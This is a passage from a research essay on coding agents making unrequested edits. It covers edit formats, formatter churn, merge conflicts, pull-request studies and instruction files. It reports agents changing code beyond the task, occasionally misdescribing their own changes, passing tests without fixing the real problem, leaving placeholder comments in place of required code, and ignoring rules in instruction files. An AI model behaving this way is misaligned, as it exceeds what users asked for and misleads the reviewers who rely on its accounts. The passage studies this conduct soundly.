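The model can also write a patch, which contains the removed and added lines and usually a few unchanged ones to show where the change goes. OpenAI's `apply_patch` tool uses this approach.

When a model rewrites a whole file, the lines it copies exactly don't appear in the diff, because Git compares the contents before and after. But each copied line is another chance to change a quotation mark, reword a comment or drop a blank line. If the new version uses Windows line endings and the old one didn't, every line counts as changed, even though the text looks the same on the screen. A search-and-replace edit can't change anything outside the passage the model supplies, though the model may supply a whole function and rewrite it.

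Whole-file rewriting survives because it is easy for a model to get right. Aider's *Editing format*, part of the coding tool's documentation, describes it as the easiest format but an expensive one in tokens, and Aider uses it by default for lesser-known models. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on each format separately and compared the average share of editing tasks it solved:

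| What the model writes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The whole code | 57.1% |
| Changed lines only, located by line number | 14.1% |
| The same, with three unchanged lines around each change | 33.2% |
| Changed passages, located by just enough quoted text | 45.7% |
| The same, with at least three unchanged lines around each change | 54.4% |
| Whole functions that contain a change | 57.3% |

The model was bad at producing exact line numbers, and numbering the lines in its input helped only partly. Quoting the old text worked much better, and rewriting whole functions worked as well as rewriting everything. But a model that rewrites a whole function can also change its other lines, so the most reliable format for a small model leaves more room for churn than some less reliable formats. The experiment measured correctness and cost but not unneeded changes, and its largest model had 14 billion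 parameters.

Sweep, which makes a coding agent for JetBrains editors, reports in its post *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* that Claude models tend to use search-and-replace, while GPT-5 does best with `apply_patch`. Sweep found that about 13% of search-and-replace calls failed in production, compared with under 1% of calls to read or search files. In 77% of the failures, the text to be replaced wasn't in the file, either because the model had reproduced it incorrectly or because the file had changed since the model read it.

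An agent can usually just retry a failed edit, but if its edits keep failing, it may rewrite the whole file instead. This may have happened to Rooster, a user who complained on Google's forum in *Extremely buggy last 24 hours* that Gemini 3 Flash kept overwriting entire files in Antigravity to make small changes, which made it impossible to see what had changed. The model's output attributed this to a blocked replacement tool, but that explanation may be wrong.

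The edit format can also affect how often a model leaves out required code. In an older test reported in Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, the model wrote a comment in place of the code in 12 tasks when it used search-and-replace and in 4 when it used a patch format.

### When a program does the reformatting

Churn can also come from a formatter, a program that rewrites code in a fixed style. If an agent runs a formatter on a folder instead of a single file, every file in the folder may change. Some editors also clean up a file when they save it, even if the agent didn't ask for that.

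Sweep found that Claude often put spaces on otherwise blank lines, which the JetBrains editor removed on saving. When Claude next tried to replace its own code, its copy of the old text no longer matched the file. After Sweep changed its harness to strip those spaces before writing the file, failures fell from 13% to 8%. An editor that strips such spaces throughout a file will also change existing lines that neither the user nor the agent meant to touch.

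### A two-line fix in a 300-line file

Suppose `invoice_date` and `invoice_month` are in the same 300-line file. The date fix changes the date pattern in `invoice_date` and the character at which `invoice_month` splits the text, for a total of two lines. The file uses two-space indentation, but after making the fix, the agent runs a formatter that indents by four.

The formatter changes 240 lines, including the two in the fix. It also replaces single quotation marks with double ones on 50 of the other lines. Meanwhile, a colleague has started a branch from the old version and changed a discount rate further down the file.

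| | Fix alone | Fix and reformatting in one commit |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reads 2 changed lines | Has to find 2 lines among 240 |
| `git blame` | Names the date fix on 2 lines | Names the date fix on 240 lines |
| `git bisect` | Leads to a commit with 2 lines to check | Leads to a commit with 240 lines to check |
| Colleague | Merges without noticing | Has to resolve a conflict |

`git blame` shows which commit last changed each line. A programmer who wants to know why a shop's software rounds totals down can normally use it to find the commit that introduced the rounding and read its message. If an agent reformatted that line in a commit about invoice dates, `git blame` shows that commit instead. The earlier history is still there, but the programmer has to run the command again on the version before the agent's commit.

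Reformatting doesn't change the number of steps a bisection takes, because the program still runs, but it makes the commit that bisection finds harder to revert. If somebody has since edited any of the 240 lines, the revert may cause a conflict that has to be resolved by hand.

### When Git reports a conflict

To merge two branches, Git compares each with their common ancestor, the last version they share. As *Merge-Bench* (2026) explains, it combines edits to different parts of a file automatically and reports a conflict when both branches have changed the same part differently. Edits to neighbouring lines usually conflict as well. For the line with the discount rate, Git has three versions:

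```text
common ancestor:     |  rate = 0.05
agent's branch:      |    rate = 0.05
colleague's branch:  |  rate = 0.07
```

The agent changed the line's indentation and the colleague changed its number, so Git pauses the merge until a person resolves the conflict. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) calls this a false conflict, because the edits overlap as text but are logically compatible. The correct line has four spaces and the new rate of 0.07, a combination that neither branch contains. Keeping the agent's version loses the new rate, while keeping the colleague's leaves one line with the wrong indentation, which may prevent a Python program from starting.

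A merge without a conflict can still break the program. Suppose the colleague had instead added a function that gets the year by splitting the text from `invoice_date` at the slashes. The agent's two-line fix removes the slashes. Because the branches changed different lines, Git would merge them without reporting a conflict, and the new function would crash. Reformatting causes the opposite problem, where Git stops the merge over edits that don't affect each other.

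### How often agents' pull requests conflict

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) has the largest count of merge conflicts. It replayed merges for 107,026 pull requests by five coding agents and found conflicts in 27.67%. The rate was about 15% for Copilot and 32% for OpenAI's Codex.

The sample contains only unmerged pull requests, either open or closed, which make up about 15% of the agents' pull requests in the source collection. If none of the merged ones had ever conflicted, the conflict rate across all the agents' pull requests would be about 4%. The true rate must be higher, because people resolve conflicts before merging, but nobody can recover those conflicts from the finished merge.

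Ogenrwot and Businge have no human pull requests for comparison. They cite a study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work. That study counted merges that people completed, so the gap between 20% and 27.67% isn't evidence that agents cause more conflicts.

Conflicts were more common in larger pull requests. The rate was 9.9% in the group with a median of two changed lines, nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines, and 32% to 33% at medians between 46 and 185 lines. It fell slightly above that. An agent that turns a two-line patch into a 240-line one probably makes a conflict more likely, but the size of the increase is uncertain because large pull requests may also involve busier files or stay open longer.

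*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) tested whether agents' pull requests conflict with each other, using one pair of simultaneously open pull requests from each project. The conflict rate was 19.8% for pairs written by the same agent and 41.7% for pairs written by two different agents. In a later paper, the same researchers compared both kinds of pair within 60 projects. The rates were 28% and 43%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance, so the larger gap in the first paper may reflect differences between the projects more than between the agents.

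*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) also found that in 47.3% of the conflicting pairs, the two pull requests had edited no file in common. This can happen when the branches started at different times. Suppose the shop merges the reformatted billing file on Tuesday. A branch started on Monday edits the discount rate in the old version of that file. A branch started on Wednesday edits only the website but contains the reformatted version. Merging the two branches produces a conflict in the billing file, even though the website change didn't touch it.

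The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of these 79 pairs from a shared starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. They couldn't check how many of the original branches would already have conflicted with the project's main branch, as the Monday branch would.

None of these studies separates conflicts over spacing from conflicts over code. Xu and colleagues classify conflicts by type, and 42% involved something other than two edits to the same part of a file, such as one branch deleting a file that the other had changed. Their data show that agents' branches often conflict, but not how often reformatting is the cause.

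### Whether formatting is a large part of over-editing

Goel and colleagues classed 5% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified as comments or formatting, which is the best estimate of formatting's share. Their totals imply roughly 950 blocks of such edits, or one for every seven patches. Edits to spacing alone must be rarer, because the category also includes comments and the documentation inside functions.

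The 5% is a share of blocks, so a run of 200 reformatted lines counts the same as one reworded comment. If a block of reformatted lines also contains the fix, the whole block counts as needed code, so the 5% leaves out some formatting churn.

The line counts suggest not much is missing. One reformatting like the shop's would change as many lines as 120 two-line fixes, so if agents often did this, their patches would be far larger than the developers'. Outside test files, the median model changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers, and the highest ratio among the 18 models was 2.03.

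Formatting churn therefore seems to be a small part of what current agents over-edit, though a single case can cause a lot of trouble. The figures come from Copilot CLI, whose editing tools replace passages or apply patches. A harness that rewrites whole files could produce more churn. The single-function experiments can't settle this because Zhu and colleagues removed formatting differences before measuring.

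### Separate commits, shared formatters and hidden whitespace

The simplest remedy is to put reformatting in its own commit. A reviewer can then check it by running the same formatter on the old file and comparing the results, instead of reading 240 lines. The team can also list the commit in a file, usually `.git-blame-ignore-revs`, and configure `git blame` to skip every commit in that file.

Git blame can skip only whole commits. If the date fix and the reformatting are in the same commit, skipping it also hides the origin of the fix. Many teams squash each pull request into one commit when they merge it, so the reformatting needs its own pull request. Separating the two changes still doesn't prevent the merge conflict for the colleague with the open branch.

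Reviewers can set Git or GitHub to hide whitespace changes. In the shop's patch, this only reduces the 240 changed lines to 52, because the new quotation marks still show. Hiding whitespace changes can also hide a bug from the reviewer. In Python, indentation decides which lines belong to an `if`, so moving `send_invoice` four spaces to the left could make the program send an invoice even when the condition is false.

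A team can prevent most of this churn by adopting one formatter and having the automated checks reject code that doesn't match its style. If an agent then runs the formatter on a file it hasn't edited, nothing changes. This works only if everyone, including the agent, uses the same version and settings. Adopting the formatter also means reformatting the whole project once, preferably when few branches are open. A formatter won't stop an agent from rewording comments or moving functions.

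Git can ignore whitespace when merging branches that are already open. On the discount line, this option would keep the colleague's two spaces and could leave a Python file that doesn't run. If the reformatting has its own commit, it is safer to merge everything before that commit into the open branch, run the same formatter there, and then tell Git to treat the reformatting as already merged.

Some merge tools compare the structure of the code instead of its lines, so they can ignore differences in indentation. They then have to rewrite the merged code as text, which can cause new churn. *Spork* (2022) presents a merge tool designed to preserve formatting. The paper shows an example in which an older tool, JDime, changed the indentation from four spaces to two and put a long condition on a single line of 280 characters.

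## What real pull requests and reviewers show

Most of the evidence so far on whole patches comes from benchmark tasks, where nobody has to maintain the resulting code. In a real project, a maintainer can merge an agent's pull request, ask for changes or close it, and GitHub keeps a public record of the decision. But that record usually leaves out the user's prompt, so readers often can't tell what the agent was asked to do.

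### The AIDev collection

Most of this research uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub up to the summer of 2025. Researchers usually study the 33,596 of them in repositories with over 100 stars. Codex opened about 65% of these and Claude Code about 1%, so an average over all the agents mostly reflects Codex. AIDev also has 6,618 pull requests by people for comparison.

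According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), pull requests by Claude Code and Codex, and most of Cursor's, appear under the developer's own account, so researchers look for other signs of an agent, such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or the line "Generated with Claude Code" in the description. Users can switch off Claude Code's line, as Popescu and colleagues point out, so some pull requests counted as human-written probably contain agents' code.

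The closest public record of what the user asked for is a linked issue, the report or proposal that the pull request is meant to resolve. Popescu and colleagues found linked issues in roughly half of Copilot's pull requests but rarely in those by Codex or Devin. For most pull requests in AIDev, then, nobody can check whether the user asked for a particular edit.

### Size and mixed purposes

Studies disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 31,268 closed agent pull requests in AIDev with 6,135 by people. The agents changed a median of 90 lines and three files, compared with 88 lines and four files for people, and the difference in lines could be due to chance. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) covered only merged pull requests, 24,014 by agents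 and 5,081 by people. In that sample, the agents touched fewer files and changed somewhat fewer lines.

The paper's counting method may explain part of that gap. It adds up the changes in every commit, so a line written in one commit and corrected in the next counts more than once. The paper reports that human pull requests typically had more commits, which would inflate the human totals. But its overall figures work out to an average of about 18 commits per agent pull request and 5 per human one. A few agent pull requests with a huge number of commits could explain the discrepancy, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

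*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had written without it in the same projects. Both groups changed a median of two files, but Claude Code's first versions added 48 lines and the developers' added 24. The gap was much wider in Popescu and colleagues' sample, where the median was 376 changed lines for Claude Code and about 60 for people. Codex was close to the human figure.

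The choice of agents and projects probably explains much of the disagreement. AIDev's averages depend heavily on Codex. Popescu and colleagues didn't limit their sample to popular projects, and over half of each agent's pull requests went to repositories with no stars, where somebody may be building a program from scratch.

These figures don't measure over-editing, because agents and people were doing different work. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 43% of agents' pull requests added features, compared with 28% of people's. All 376 lines of a new feature may be necessary, but 20 lines would be too many for the shop's date fix.

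Watanabe and colleagues also found that 39.9% of 213 merged Claude Code pull requests served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of 221 by people. The most common combinations paired tests with a feature, a bug fix or a refactoring. Google's guide for its engineers would require those tests in the same change, so many of these pull requests aren't the tangled changes that reviewers complain about. The study doesn't show whether the user had asked for both parts.

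### Whether the description matches the change

A pull request description that mentions every edit would at least help a reviewer find the unrequested ones. Two of the AIDev studies used language models to score descriptions written by people and agents, with different results. Pham and Ghaleb found that people's descriptions were slightly more similar to the commit messages (0.88 against 0.86 for agents, where 1 is the closest match). Ogenrwot and Businge compared descriptions with the diff instead, and found that agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to it.

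Both differences are small, and neither score measures whether an edit was requested. If the shop's agent adds a date library that the user never asked for and says so in the description, the description still matches the diff. An edit that the description leaves out or gets wrong is more worrying. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which reviews the AIDev research, cites work by Gong and colleagues showing that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes.

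Agents also write long pull request descriptions. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, the median description was 355 words for Claude Code's pull requests and 56 for the developers' own. A long description may save a reviewer time on a complicated diff, but it is a lot to read for a two-line fix.

### What people removed later

If an agent adds a function that nobody needs, someone may eventually delete it. Pham and Ghaleb tracked new functions and classes in three programming languages. Later commits removed 7.33% of the ones agents added and 4.10% of the ones people added. The removed code had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent added it and 34 days if a person did.

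Early removal is consistent with agents adding surplus code, but there are other possible explanations. Pham and Ghaleb point out that agents did more work on documentation and tests, which change often. They also identified functions by searching the diffs for words such as `def`, so a renamed function would probably count as removed. Popescu and colleagues found that agents' code was rewritten more than people's within three weeks, but they describe the differences as small. They suggest formatting and documentation as possible causes for Claude Code, but didn't test this.

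### Why reviewers reject or revise pull requests

Researchers in three studies read the discussions of rejected agent pull requests and recorded the main reason for each rejection. Watanabe and colleagues covered 92 pull requests by Claude Code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) covered 109 from each of AIDev's five agents and 109 by people. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covered a total of 600 from the same five agents.

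| Study | Rejected for size or surplus | Rejected as too complex | No explanation available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 3.3% | 1.1% | 64.1% had no feedback |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents only | 1.5% | 0.2% | 69.0% had no feedback |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 4%, including features the project didn't want | No separate category | 38% had no meaningful human review |

Reviewers seldom cited surplus changes when they rejected agent pull requests, but they usually gave no reason at all. Nakashima and colleagues had an explanation for about 169 of the 545 rejected agent pull requests. Eight of those 169, or about 5%, were rejected as too large, and seven of the eight came from Claude Code. None of the 109 rejected human pull requests was rejected for its size, but at the agents' overall rate of 8 in 545, one would expect fewer than two, so this isn't good evidence of a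 difference.

A pull request can also be "too large" without containing unrequested edits. In one of these cases, the contributor apologised for the size and promised to split the work into smaller pull requests, so every part of it may have been wanted. Similarly, a maintainer in the sample by Ehsani and colleagues called a pull request "a LOT to review" and asked for smaller ones.

Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged agent pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones. When one of each is picked at random, the chance that the unmerged one changes more lines is 17 percentage points higher than the chance that it changes fewer. They also claim that each additional line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but their regression implies a drop of only about 0.3% for a thousand lines. Each failed automated check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge, a much stronger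 link than the one with size. Large patches may have more chances to fail such checks. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that, among rejected fixes, those with technical problems changed the most lines.

Many rejections had nothing to do with the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand. They attributed 35.7% to the agent's failure and 31.2% to causes such as duplicated work or inactivity, and found no visible reason for the other 33.1%. They conclude that rejection rates greatly overstate agents' errors, though agent failures account for 53% of the rejections with a visible reason. The agent-failure category covers changes that didn't work, so a rejected patch that fixed the dates but added three unwanted options wouldn't clearly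 belong in it.

A reviewer who wants the fix but not the extras is more likely to ask for a revision than to reject the whole pull request. Watanabe and colleagues found revisions after the first commit in 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests, against 41.5% for the developers' own. They classified the revisions in those 214 Claude Code pull requests, often under several headings:

| Type of revision | Share of revised pull requests |
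|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Refactoring | 27.1% |
| Code style | 23.4% |
| Tests | 16.4% |
| New features | 15.4% |

None of the categories covers removing unrequested code. Some refactoring removed such code indirectly, for example by combining start-up code that the agent had repeated in several places. In other cases the agent had done too little, and people added a missing test or extended a feature. Several bug fixes made the agent's code handle errors more strictly. In one, the program had only given a warning and carried on when a file operation failed, and the revision made it stop.

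### Patches that passed the tests but not the review

METR's March 2026 study has no silent rejections because maintainers had to give a reason when they rejected a patch. The study covered 296 patches by five models for three Python projects and found, as described earlier, that about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench would not have been merged.

METR offered the maintainers three main reasons, which separate plain failure from objections to scope and quality. The third column applies them to the shop:

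| Reason | METR's description | An example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs | Some invoice dates are still wrong |
| Breaks other code | The patch touches unrelated code and causes breakages | The changed `receipt_date` confuses customers |
| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | The agent adds a helper and an option for each customer |

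The second reason describes a harmful collateral change. METR gives the frequency of each reason only in a chart. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes many of the rejections as functional errors, where the patch passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. The "about half" figure is therefore not a rate of over-editing.

The mix of reasons for failure differed between models. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. That fits the single-function experiments, in which GPT-5 made far more excess edits than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although code quality also covers other problems, such as ignoring a naming convention. Claude Opus 4 passed review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were for quality alone. As agents get better at fixing bugs, a growing share of reviewers' objections may be about how the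 agents fixed them.

METR's procedure probably hid some unrequested edits, because the researchers removed leftover debugging files before the review and told the maintainers to disregard the usual requirements for tests. But the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for agents in use today.

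### Who reads the pull requests

*Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of a human review. In Peralta and colleagues' sample of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign of feedback or a correction by the reviewer.

Some pull requests were merged too fast for anyone to have read the diff on GitHub. Popescu and colleagues report a median merge time of half a minute for Codex pull requests. They suggest that the work may have been simple, or that users may have already read the code in the agent's own interface. Of the merged pull requests written by people, 43.3% also took less than ten minutes.

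Copilot can open a draft pull request by itself, while Codex opens one only after a person approves. Peralta and colleagues found feedback or a reviewer's correction in 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests and in 1 of 167 by Codex. Codex's users may have corrected its work before opening the pull request, and the public record would not include those corrections, so we can't conclude from these counts that Copilot makes far more mistakes or unwanted edits.

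### What users discard before anyone else sees it

Suppose the shop's agent makes the date fix but also adds a new library and reformats a file. The user rejects the patch, tells the agent to change only the date, and opens a pull request with two changed lines. A researcher who finds that pull request in AIDev will think the agent was restrained, because the rejected edits aren't in it. If the user instead gives up and fixes the date by hand, there is no agent pull request to find.

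Studies of merged pull requests, such as Ogenrwot and Businge's, also exclude those that maintainers rejected. Unmerged pull requests tend to be larger, so leaving them out makes agents look more restrained than they are. The human comparison group has a similar bias, since people discard bad drafts too. But an agent can produce several complete patches in the time a person takes to write one, and its user may discard more of them.

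If a Cursor user spends 40 minutes undoing changes to a page's styling, AIDev has no record of it. This may be why the problem seems so much worse in the forum complaints than in the pull request studies. To count such edits, a researcher would need session records that include each prompt, each version of the code and the parts the user undid.

### Whether extra edits cost reviewers time

Some unrequested edits, such as the reformatting of the shop's billing file, clearly waste reviewers' time, but the total time wasted is less clear. In the median SWE-bench task, agents changed no more lines of code than the developers did, and most of the extra edits were tests, which some reviewers want.

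Evidence that longer changes take longer to review is also limited beyond the correlation in Google's records. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* assumes that more changes require more effort but doesn't measure effort. The number of lines is also a crude guide to reviewing time. A reviewer might check eighty reformatted lines in a minute by running the formatter, then spend ten minutes finding out whether an order can lack a date.

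Watanabe and colleagues found that Claude Code's pull requests added twice as many lines as the developers' own. The median time to merge was 1.23 hours for Claude Code's pull requests and 1.04 hours for the developers', a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the extra lines made no extra work for reviewers, because most of that time may be waiting, and a reviewer who skims a long diff can merge it as quickly as a short one. Peralta and colleagues say they had no data on how long reviews took, so they couldn't estimate how much effort reviewers put in.

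The amount of review work depends on the number of patches as well as their length. If agents double a team's output and the team reviews all of it, there is roughly twice as much to read, even if no patch contains an unnecessary line. A team that feels overwhelmed by agents' pull requests may therefore blame over-editing for a problem caused mostly by the number of pull requests.

When nobody reads the diff, an unneeded edit takes no reviewing time, but someone may later have to track down a bug it caused, such as invoices with no date. A study that measured only reviewing time would not count that work, and its results might even make teams that had stopped reviewing look better.

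An experiment could measure how unrequested edits affect review. Researchers would give reviewers the same fix with or without the extra edits, assigned at random, and record how long each review took and whether the reviewer caught a planted mistake. METR's maintainers recorded the time they spent on each of the 296 patches, but METR's note doesn't include those times. If somebody labelled the unrequested edits in those patches, the times could be used for a first estimate of how much the edits lengthen review.

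## Whether asking for smaller changes works

The easiest remedy for unrequested edits is to ask the agent not to make them. This clearly helps on short functions, where researchers have measured the effect of changing one sentence of the prompt. The evidence from whole repositories is weaker and seems at first to contradict this finding.

### One clause added to the request

The single-function results described earlier came from a request that ended "Fix and complete my function." Zhu and colleagues also ran all 50 model settings with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added to that sentence. They changed nothing else in the prompt or the tests.

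The average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in every setting. For a function of average length (110 tokens), this is like going from at least 21 unneeded token edits to 14. The fix itself usually takes one or two. Added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%.

| Model | Reasoning | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the clause | Passed, plain request | Passed, with the clause |
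|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen3 235B 2507 | No | 0.30 | 0.30 | 72% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0.23 | 0.17 | 82% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 0.07 | 0.06 | 92% | 93% |

The clause generally reduced excess editing most in the models that over-edited most, though Qwen3 hardly changed. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess of Claude Opus 4.7 without it, so a developer who wants small patches may gain more from changing the model than the prompt.

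A model could also make its patches smaller by leaving out part of the fix, so the higher pass rate is reassuring. The rate may have risen because some of the unneeded edits had been breaking functions. But DeepSeek R1's pass rate fell by about four points.

The experiment may exaggerate the benefit for an ordinary user. Its plain request includes the word "complete", which invites extra code, and the clause may partly just cancel that effect. Adding the clause to a request like "fix this function" might bring a smaller improvement.

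Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one small model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Excess edit distance | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The stricter wordings worked better here than the one in the main experiment. A three-line limit suits this benchmark because no fix needs more than two lines, but the user in the shop doesn't know how many lines the date fix will take.

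### Why the studies seem to disagree

The prompt in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* told models to "ONLY fix the bugs" and "Make minimal edits," and not to write a new solution, reformat correct lines or touch comments. Some models still had low precision. This shows how much over-editing remained with the instructions in place, but not whether the instructions reduced it.

The same paper also reports a separate comparison on 500 programs, without the instructions that limited what to edit. Precision fell for every model compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex scored below 20%, compared with about 40% on the main set with the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most precise models with the instructions, fell below 60%. In both controlled experiments, asking for small edits helped a lot, but some models still made many unneeded ones.

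Luo and colleagues' study of 28 leaderboard systems is harder to reconcile with them. Systems whose prompts explicitly asked for small patches changed 209% more lines than the developers did, compared with 191% more for systems with no such instruction and 50% more for those with only an implicit one. The researchers conclude that how a system produces a repair affects patch size far more than the wording of its prompt.

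| Study | What the researchers compared | Code the model worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The same models with and without one clause | One function of about ten lines |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | The same models with and without limits on what to edit | Short programs with planted bugs |
| Luo and colleagues | Different systems, some of which had an instruction | Whole repositories |

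The 28 systems differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the instruction's effect. People are also more likely to write "keep the patch small" into a prompt after seeing patches that are too large. If an instruction cut a system's patches from four times the size of the developers' patches to three times, the system would still appear in the data as one with an explicit instruction and large patches.

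The instruction may still have less effect in a repository. A model that repairs one function answers right after reading the request, but an agent also reads files, runs commands and revises its work, so the instruction may be many thousands of tokens back by the time it writes the patch. An agent can also add tests, scripts and other new files, which a request to "keep the original code" doesn't forbid. In the shop, an agent could follow that request exactly and still add a date library.

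Repeating the instruction may not be enough. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the prompts for later attempts also asked for minimal edits, but precision mostly didn't improve. To establish whether the instruction works, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same repository tasks with and without it and measure the patches.

### Standing instructions in a file

A developer who wants small patches every time will probably put the rule in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that the file's contents stay in the prompt throughout the session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) notes that Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md by default, so a team with both files has to import one into the other or its rule may never reach the model.

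Researchers disagree about whether these files help agents, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) summarises some experiments in which the files raised costs without clearly helping agents solve more tasks, and others in which they improved success or saved time. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that commits made after a project adopted such a file tended to match its rules. The agents may have followed the rules, or the developers may have written down what everyone was already doing.

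Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested obedience more directly. They added one rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks from ten repositories. It required the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function the agent added or modified. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment. The researchers phrased the rule in four ways:

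| Phrasing of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify... without..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Even Opus 5 broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions. The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the others in a different harness, qwen-code, so the very low scores on the right may be due to the harness as much as the models.

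The "if" version did worse than a direct instruction for every model that followed the rule often enough to compare. The "never" version did much worse for Sonnet 5, but for Opus 5 the difference could be due to chance. This suggests writing "Edit only the code that the task needs" instead of "Never edit unrelated code". But the study tested only one sentence for each phrasing, and its "never" sentence is awkward because it forbids leaving something out.

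The comment rule also requires no judgment, since the agent only has to remember to add `# @tracked`. But to follow "make only necessary changes", the agent has to decide what is necessary, and it may judge the shop's input check to be part of the repair. Compliance with a rule about small patches could therefore be lower than these figures. This fits Karpathy's experience, described earlier, that instructions in his CLAUDE.md file didn't stop agents from changing unrelated code.

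Some rules work better as automatic checks than as prompt instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the tool and 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. Automatic checks suit rules about things a program can count, such as the files in a patch, but not rules that require judging whether a helper function was needed.

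### What happens in long sessions

McMillan used a similar comment rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Varying the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect, although developers often assume that agents overlook rules in long files. Moving the rule from the top to the bottom, splitting the instructions over several files, and, in some sessions, adding a second file that contradicted the rule also had no detectable effect.

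Compliance fell as the session went on. Each further function the agent wrote was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of including the comment. At that rate, an agent that started at 90% compliance would be at about 84% after ten more functions. The actual decline was less steady, with much of it in the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, and it appeared in two of the three tasks that required many functions, so it still needs to be confirmed in a study designed to test for it.

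Compliance also depended on the task. It differed by 26 percentage points between restructuring an existing sidebar and building a new page of charts, although both required about the same number of functions. A rule that works on one task may therefore not work on another.

*ContextEcho* (2026) studied much longer work in 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex. Models drifted from their usual manner over the sessions, and for some of them, greater drift was associated with longer outputs and weaker compliance with a required output format or interface. A single corrective intervention restored the usual manner of nearly all the models tested. Repeating the small-patch rule before an important edit might help in the same way, but the benchmark didn't test that.

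### Planning first and splitting the task

Many developers ask the agent for a plan before it writes any code. In the shop, if the plan mentioned `receipt_date`, the user could strike it out in a few seconds. This works only if the user reads the plan and the agent follows it.

The evidence for planning is mostly indirect. Telling Qwen3-14B to find the bug before fixing it more than halved its excess edits, but asking for the smallest patch reduced them more, as the table of wordings shows. Leaderboard systems that gave the model code selected by its structure, such as particular functions, changed 73% more lines than the developers did, while those that gave it the full repository changed 221% more. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving a model more code leads it to edit more widely, though these systems also differed in other ways.

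Planning can also make a patch larger. In the comparison of multi-agent arrangements described earlier, adding planning and critique roles made the code more complex but didn't help it pass more tests. Planning probably helps when it locates the fault, but a list of possible improvements gives the agent more to build.

Splitting a task keeps each session short, which should help if compliance fades as an agent writes more functions. It may also reduce omissions, since models in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tended to leave more bugs unfixed when a program had more bugs. But a user who asks for `invoice_date` in one session and `invoice_month` in another will have broken software in between, so changes that depend on each other should stay in one session.

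### When the agent changes too little

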